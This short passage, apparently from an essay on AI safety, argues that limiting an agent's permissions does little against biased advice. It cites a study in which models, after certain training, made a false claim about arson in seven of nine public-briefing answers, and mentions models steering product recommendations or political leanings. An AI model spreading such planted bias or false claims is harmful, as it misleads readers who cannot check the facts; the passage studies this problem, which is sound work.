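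Limiting an agent's permissions does almost nothing to prevent biased advice. A chatbot doesn't need to run a command that software could block in order to recommend a particular VPN, or to lean right on criminal justice after training on text about economics. Tian and Rizoiu's models made the false claim about arson most often when asked for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers. An agent permitted only to write text could produce the same briefing, and a reader would need to know the police figures to spot the error.
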